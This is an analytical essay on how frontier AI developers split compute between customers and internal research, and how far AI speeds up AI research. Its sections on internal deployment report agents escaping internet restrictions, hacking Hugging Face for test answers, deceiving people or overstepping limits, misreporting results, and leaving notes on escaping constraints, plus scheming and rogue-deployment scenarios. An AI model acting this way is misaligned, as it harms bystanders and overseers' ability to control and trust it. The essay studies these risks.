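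A commentary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* reverses Ball's argument. It holds that barring the public from a model does not slow development and probably speeds it up slightly, because it frees resources. This may well be true for a few months. Anthropic links its current capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months in advance, and it owes several suppliers a minimum payment however little it uses. Chips already on order arrive whether or not customers have access, so a brief suspension can leave researchers with more chips. Not all of the freed capacity would reach them, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to move the chips that serve their models through cloud partners to research. A long suspension would reduce the money for the next round of orders. Sales therefore affect research with a delay of a year or more, so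 both sides can find evidence for their view.

### The economic value of ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett also argue that, for the economy as a whole, research would not be the most valuable use of a technology that could automate all of it. They accept that such a technology would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth even if it were used only for research.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from the United States between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Official statisticians attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett assume that public research contributed the same amount, which brings research's total share to about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and most of the rest came from sources such as better management,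 practice on the job and the spread of know-how.

By their figures, 1 percent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of 1 percent more research. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They reason that if most of the wage bill goes to ordinary work, most of the value of automation lies there too. Companies also have less reason to use AI for research because much of the benefit goes to others.

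The figures may understate research's contribution, because its benefits are hard to trace. Erdil and Barnett respond by making a deliberately generous assumption, that research drives all productivity growth beyond what extra labour and equipment explain. Even then, 1 percent more research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of 1 percent more labour. This is a strong argument about the economy as a whole.

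Erdil and Barnett's argument is weaker when applied to who leads in AI, because AI workers will be scarce at first and their owner will have to decide where to use them. Suppose a developer can run a million of them. In an economy of 160 million workers, they would add 0.6 percent to the workforce and, by Erdil and Barnett's measure, a little under 0.4 percent to output. In a field with 10,000 human researchers, the same million would multiply the workforce a hundredfold. Past research contributed little to growth partly because nobody could expand it nearly that fast.

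How much a hundredfold workforce would achieve depends on compute. Erdil and Barnett think the software feedback loop would have about an even chance of sustaining itself if researchers were the only input, but they expect a shortage of chips to hold it back. They use a figure from US manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7, and write that an elasticity this low would stop the loop before software became ten times as efficient.

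Erdil and Barnett's conclusion depends on where the loop starts. In the faster of the two cases worked out earlier, with returns to research of 1.5, progress accelerates only while labour accounts for more than two-thirds of the combined contribution of labour and compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, that share falls as AI workers multiply. If it starts at 80 percent, the acceleration ends once software is about five times as good, in line with what Erdil and Barnett expect, but if it starts at 90 percent, the acceleration lasts until software is about 33 times as good. They also use an elasticity from manufacturing as a stand-in, since they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu later tried to estimate one, and their figures fell on both sides of the elasticity threshold.

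Such shortages also make a boom from ordinary automation less likely. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which machines gradually take over tasks in the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates over 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and only 19 percent higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow perhaps ten times as fast as it does today. If they rely on bottlenecks to rule out explosive research, they also have to account for bottlenecks in offices and factories.

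A larger problem is that economic value and strategic importance are different. A training method that shortened the path to the next model by three months would barely show up in national accounts, yet it could determine which company released that model first. Erdil and Barnett may be right that most of the money is in ordinary work, but that doesn't settle which company gets ahead.

### What outside users contribute

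A developer also learns things from wide use that it can't learn from its own staff. OpenAI had about 910 million weekly users at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and it quickly saw how they reacted to its models. ChatGPT's growth slowed, reportedly because of GPT-5, and recovered after OpenAI released "warmer" successors. OpenAI would probably not have learned that the public found GPT-5 cold if only a few thousand engineers had been using it to debug training code.

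The same example shows the limits of such feedback, because a warmer manner doesn't help anyone design an experiment. Complaints from professional programmers are much more relevant to research, and Anthropic has many professional customers. More than 11,900 of them brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Together they must have code, deadlines and odd requirements that no research laboratory would think to imitate.

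Outside users also find faults. Anthropic warned investors that a model's unexpected abilities may not become apparent until after deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amazon told the US government in June about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer that keeps a model to itself avoids this embarrassment but has fewer people looking for weaknesses.

Internal use also has advantages, because staff can say precisely what went wrong, share the full record of a session and try a fix the same day. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour by monitoring internal use. For AI research in particular, a developer may learn more from a few hundred expert users than from millions of people asking everyday questions.

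Customers' trust is harder to measure. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in the latest year as in the year before, which suggests that they came to rely on its models for more of their work, though they may have done so because they had few alternatives rather than because they trusted the models. Persuading a hospital or a bank to depend on a model takes time, and a company that has only used its models in house would be starting late.

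These benefits are all plausible, but their effect on later models is hard to isolate. The financial argument relies largely on figures from Anthropic's prospectus and estimates derived from them, and the case for feedback is based mostly on examples.

### How developers divide their compute

If commercial use mattered as much to developers as research, we might expect them to give it a similar share of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a chart of Epoch's data, shows that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use far more compute for research than for serving customers.

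| Developer | Period | Training, research and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| MiniMax | 2025 | 78% | 22% |
| Z.ai | 2025 | 95% | 5% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

The Anthropic rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates, based on the prospectus, of how the company divided its spending on compute. Most of the remainder went to free access to Claude. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. The share for customers fell in the same year that revenue grew fourteenfold.

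Anthropic wrote that customer demand consistently exceeds its compute, which it describes as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue on average, yet it kept about two-thirds of its compute for work that earns nothing until later. The next dollar spent on serving might have brought in less, but a company interested only in this year's sales would surely have moved more chips from research to customers.

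Not all of that work is research use, because the category also covers training the next commercial model and any other work that staff do with Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. The final training run may be a fairly small part of the category. Epoch AI found that such runs took a small share of the research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which leaves most of it for experiments and other development work. No comparable split exists for Google and Meta, because their frontier laboratories share chips with cloud customers and other parts of the business.

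Defenders of the commercial view can accept these figures, since somebody had to pay for the two-thirds. But they then concede that commercial strength may matter because it pays for research. Anthropic apparently sees its own business this way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and he reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, a developer would need customers much less if its investors were willing to fund equally good research. It would still have to persuade them to keep paying, and Anthropic's compute alone now costs close to $40 billion a year.

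## The view that the use matters, not the model

Anthropic's researchers and its customers share one pool of chips and often use the same model. People who think the use matters, not the model, start from this overlap. They think a model's strategic importance depends on who runs it, what it can access, how many copies run at once and who monitors it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, made an early case for this view in January 2025, when most companies' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* likens such tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can harm other people before its release. A thief might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act against its developer's intentions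 during training or internal use. Testing just before release is too late to guard against these risks, so METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

Theft fits the view less well than the other two dangers because the risk comes from the model existing, whether or not it is in use. METR points out that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is running them.

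### What sets internal research use apart

A customer's model can change only what the customer connects it to, while a model used inside the company that developed it may be able to reach the code, data and clusters that produce new models. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read, write and execute. A model that reviews the company's code can read its trade secrets, and one that writes training code affects how the next model learns. If it can also launch jobs and merge its own changes, it may do so before any engineer has looked at them.

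In 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which permissions companies granted, but some is now available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and in 35 percent of those that involved launching them.

Stix and colleagues also expect pressure to keep internal safeguards light, because safeguards often make a model less capable and there are no customers to reassure. Staff may even be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues cite a public product, xAI's Grok 3, which at one point reportedly had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An employee with the same control over an internal model could tell it to put his own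 interests first.

The scale of use is easier to measure. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. More than a tenth of the researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. A rich customer could buy as much agent work, but would pay the list price, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running it.

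Outsiders see little of this use. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists reasons why independent safety researchers may have weaker models than company staff. A developer may release its best model late or never, and the public version may have restrictive safeguards or cost too much. Outsiders may also be unable to train it further.

The post also shows why a constant delay could matter more over time. It uses a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 1,700 times as fast in May 2029. A model three months older would make it about 2 times as fast on the first date and 84 times as fast on the second. Insiders' research would therefore go from 1.4 times to 20 times as fast as that of people with the older model. These figures are highly speculative, and they matter only if progress accelerates.

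Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and told it how their staff used and monitored them. METR assessed the companies' use of AI as a whole, whether or not a release was due. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

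This scrutiny depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left the exercise without public notice, and METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its judgement calls. METR got deeper access at Anthropic for a study published in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made the study harder for others to check. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's notice that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

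### A flawed model that shapes its successor

Stix and colleagues worry most about what they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one of their scenarios, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more compute and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks start to slow the work. If the model quietly gets around a rule and works faster as a result, training rewards the evasion along with the result. After enough rounds, the model evades rules habitually while also writing the code for its successor.

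Faster progress makes such a habit harder to catch. Stix and colleagues imagine a model that raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but because such gains multiply, the rate doubles, and a year's progress would take six months. People would then have half as long to examine each model before the company used it to help develop the next. Such a speedup no longer seems far-fetched. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November study found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one, though METR measured this with benchmark scores.

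A model could do a lot of damage through subtle sabotage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* mentions fudged numbers, buried results and hints that lead researchers towards dead ends. These are hard to spot in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The article also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints, though this falls far short of corrupting a successor's training.

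So far there is better evidence for a more ordinary problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But a model can pass on errors without such a plan. Mythos Preview, for example, recorded a lucky timing as a new best, and a false result of that kind could end up in a later model's training code. Repeating the experiment would catch many such errors, if someone took the time.

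### A small group with a large automated workforce

The danger of concentrated power arises even if the model does exactly what it is told. Large projects normally need many people, who can refuse, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could lose this check on its leaders once AI systems do most of the work.

Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group might begin with legitimate projects and drift into personal ones, or it might intend from the start to seize power. If the model were better than top human experts at political persuasion, cyber operations and military command, a handful of people could attempt a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. They also describe a slower route, in which governments come to depend on a company's systems for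 critical decisions and power shifts to the company without anyone planning it.

They think outsiders might get no warning, because a company that accelerated its research through software alone would not have to build conspicuous new data centres. This argument holds only if research can speed up a great deal without extra chips, which is still unsettled.

The argument is about what future systems might make possible, and today's agents are poorly suited to such a plot. METR found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at engineering. Access is also fairly broad now. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, so the company would first have to take its best models away from most of its researchers.

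A company could have good reasons to restrict a model to a few selected teams. Stix and colleagues recognise that this lowers the risk from unchecked access but may also reduce accountability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way during its 24-hour review. If a company kept such a restriction in place for a year, it would protect itself in case the model was flawed, but it would also create the conditions for a small group to misuse the model if it worked as intended.

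### The OpenAI cases of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which internal models had affected people outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first, which involved an unreleased general-purpose model built to work alone for long periods. Staff gave the model a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. Its instructions were to report the result only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model got past the restrictions on its internet access and published the result.

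OpenAI quickly closed the submission. After this and other incidents, it paused access to the model, added monitoring and later restored limited use. Outsiders suffered no obvious harm and may have benefited, since several later record submissions built on the method. Still, the company had lost control of where its research went. According to Transformer, at least ten weeks passed before the public heard about the incident.

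The other case was much more serious. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Both ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments took part in unauthorised exchanges.

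Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents obtained limited private data from the company. They also got into accounts on four other services, an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never aboard.

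OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events of July 7 to 13.

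GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack supports the claim that use matters. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that its product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the same model was more dangerous in the laboratory than in OpenAI's products. OpenAI sells the model, so it has an interest in saying this.

Other details show that the model mattered too. The internal prototype did most of the damage, although it was similar in scale to Sol and both ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI traces the prototype's behaviour partly to a training run that reinforced increasingly complex cheating. In the benchmark case, earlier models had faced the same barrier and given up. The risk evidently depends on the model and its setting together, so the claim that the use matters, not the model, is too strong.

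The attack on Hugging Face is also only indirect evidence about research use, because the agents were taking a hacking test rather than building a successor. It shows that an internal model can harm bystanders. The attack also affected the pace of research, because OpenAI delayed major training runs in response.

### Where research use begins and ends

An engineer may use the same model for both product work and research, and some tasks serve both. OpenAI's figures on research tasks include writing code for the systems that run finished models. Making this code faster lowers the cost of both offering ChatGPT and running experiments. If a rule applied only to research use, it would be hard to say whether it covered this work, and a company could easily describe the work in whichever way suited it.

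Defenders can answer that nobody has to sort individual requests. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment by who has access, which is easier to establish than an engineer's intent. Their definition also covers a lot of harmless office work, which they partly address by distinguishing levels of delegation, from occasional help, through support for part of a project, to a virtual worker that makes decisions on its own. An assistant that drafts emails would then need much less attention than an agent that manages training runs, even if both used the same weights.

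Customers also use commercial models for AI research. When the company Prime Intellect tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the small-model benchmark, Opus found the submission by OpenAI's unreleased internal model, built on it and credited it.

One reply is that Prime Intellect could not use Opus to rewrite Anthropic's training code or choose the data for the next Claude. This is a good answer for a start-up or a university, but a weaker one for a rival frontier developer, which has its own clusters and training code and could use thousands of copies of a competitor's commercial model to work on them. The rival would still lack the competitor's weights and the version without safeguards, but it would have most of what makes research use distinctive. The view is stronger if it is about access to frontier-scale compute and training code, whoever built the model, with internal deployment as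 only the most common case.

Even in that form, the view applies only to models above a certain level of ability. Stix and colleagues confine their argument to highly advanced general systems, because smaller ones are less likely to pose severe risks however a company uses them. They also describe AI research as both something a model can do and something people use it for. OpenAI also kept GPT-4 in house for months, but it could not work alone for long enough to do what the company's agents did in July 2026.

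## How much models speed up AI research today

All three views depend partly on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it, given the same staff, chips and other inputs. If models made research ten times faster today, few people would doubt that their use in research sets them apart from general commercial models, but if the speed-up were only 1.1 times, revenue from customers would probably matter more. Published figures range from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of more than fifty times, mostly because they measure different things.

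### Code and the rest of research

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90 percent or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is more careful, but it leaves out some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code that ordinary software generated.

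This share doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Even a perfect measure of coding speed would not measure how much faster research gets, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of research time and a model makes it ten times faster. In a 100-day project, the 30 days of coding shrink to 3 and the other 70 stay the same. The project now takes 73 days, so research is about 1.37 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of about 1.43 times. To double the pace of research, AI would have to save half the total time, which is more than coding takes up in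 this example.

Amdahl's law applies at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. Claude now checks every proposed change as well, and the company calculates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. AI can therefore speed up a larger share of the work, which would raise the limit of 1.43.

The example also assumes that people keep doing the same projects. In practice, they write more code when coding takes less time. A researcher who still spends 30 percent of the day coding but codes ten times as fast does in one day what would have taken 3.7 days by hand. That researcher could honestly report a speed-up of 3.7, although much of the extra code may be worth little. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer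 in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so it did not bring the next model four years closer. In the worked example, the real speed-up is between 1.37 and 3.7, depending on how useful the extra code is.

### What researchers estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes most of the extra work people take on because AI makes code easier to produce. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

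Other surveys have found smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey, published in May 2026, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an influential 2025 study that found programmers were less productive with the AI tools of that time. Those tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. But METR's research also shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and they may still do so with better tools.

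Risk assessments can depend heavily on such surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model already scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative.

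Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is well below the figure from its March poll. The company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two estimates are compatible if people spend much of a project waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff work takes up 60 percent of a project's length and waiting for chips to finish computing takes up the rest. Making each person four times as productive would then speed up the whole project by a factor of only about 1.8.

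### Tests with a fixed goal

Models do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

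The comparison between the two models is more informative than the 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Good engineers have already spent years working on frontier developers' training code, and AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1 percent on code of that kind. Today's models would probably do better than that, but would fall far short of a fiftyfold speed-up.

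In another Anthropic study, Claude agents had more freedom and designed every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

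This is impressive, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Researchers deciding what the next model needs don't have a score like the one the agents used to measure their progress as they tried each idea.

System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show a similar pattern. In the results that Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Progress on optimisation may also stop soon after the models find the easy gains.

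### Research without a score to maximise

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

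Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for chips and full web access. Both did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 experts the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The research was poor. The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the initial ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began arguing that no detector of the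 kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded to this warning by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

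Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, in case their software had held Opus back. The new agent found a better dataset but made no novel contribution, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company limits the model's help with frontier AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, so the low scores probably don't come from bias alone.

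How much this matters depends on what kind of research drives progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, agents could speed up most of the field even if they can't write a good conference paper. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, since its product does that kind of work well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

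Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the two choices. It rated the model's choice better 51 percent of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues cite this among the best evidence for acceleration. The increase shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' choices were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

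The label "open-ended" can also mislead, because some of the tasks it covers have a clear test of success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude again judged the results. One task was to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. This help is valuable, and nobody could have specified the steps in advance, but everyone knew that success meant the jobs would stop crashing. The agents in Kirgis's study, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

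### How often people still step in

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

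OpenAI's AI research intern still needs a good deal of help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, monitored training runs and fixed infrastructure problems, and they rarely did high-level planning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, their success rates generally rose between January and July, and they took over some troubleshooting from OpenAI's support teams.

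An intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour spent fixing the agent's work, and the speedup depends heavily on which it is. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. If the researcher spends one hour explaining it, stepping in and checking the result, and the agent always succeeds, the task goes six times faster. But if the agent fails half the time and the researcher then has to do the work by hand, the average time rises to four hours and the task goes only 1.5 times faster. A figure that covers only successful tasks leaves out the time lost to failures.

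OpenAI's other figures measure effort. When the company announced the intern, its agents did about 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours a researcher worked, according to Gear Live (2026). By October the figure was 5.7. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". It had also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run models for writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so the increase mainly shows how new the practice is.

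The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI is a more relevant measure. It reached a record in August and was correlated with use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But researchers also had much more compute by then, so they would have run more experiments even without Codex. OpenAI has given one example of time saved on an actual model. It says GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution doesn't appear in the 81-page system card.

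Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, measures how much of the company's research AI does. It rates pieces of work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

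The rise from February to August is striking even if the level is uncertain. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from internal records such as Slack messages. It also used its own models to make the ratings. Like the share of code, the index doesn't measure time saved. It could even rise without people handing over any of their existing work. If a team does 100 tasks itself and its agents lead 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, the agents lead 26 percent of the total, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. About 30,000 agents are at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, so some of their work is probably of this kind.

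### Whether progress itself has accelerated

Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve rather than how people work. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found about two years' worth of progress in one year. According to the organisation Globaia, this estimate is higher than the one in an Anthropic system card mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

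If the estimate is right, it is the best evidence so far of a large change, and it is more recent than Anthropic's statement in August that research was not yet going twice as fast. But the estimate measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, while a research speed-up measures the effect of AI with everything else held fixed. The models may also improve faster because the company has more chips, more staff or better training data. Those inputs were already growing, and their steady growth could also have contributed to the earlier, slower trend. To credit AI with the whole doubling, one would have to know that none of them had started to grow faster or become more productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

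AI agents cannot explain an earlier acceleration in AI progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, notes that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in its index from early 2024. That was about a year before Claude Code, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Something else must have sped up progress then, and it could happen again. Todd thinks researchers clearly get more done with AI's help, but he doubts the gain is big enough to speed up progress greatly.

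### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Even a real doubling could be a one-off. Research would go twice as fast from then on, but it would not keep getting faster unless better models sped it up further. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how large the effect of each improvement has to be. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the result has to exceed 1:

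returns to research × effect of better models on research effort × effect of better algorithms on models

They set the first quantity, r, at 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a model of given ability needs). They estimate the third at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which works out to roughly 15 percent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By these estimates, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

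The second quantity is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation from the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by less than half, but research effort would have to double to sustain the loop. The next round would then yield even less, and the acceleration would die out.

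The calculation is deliberately rough, and it combines figures for two different models. Staff reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. The paper also considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, the return would be only about 4 percent per point.

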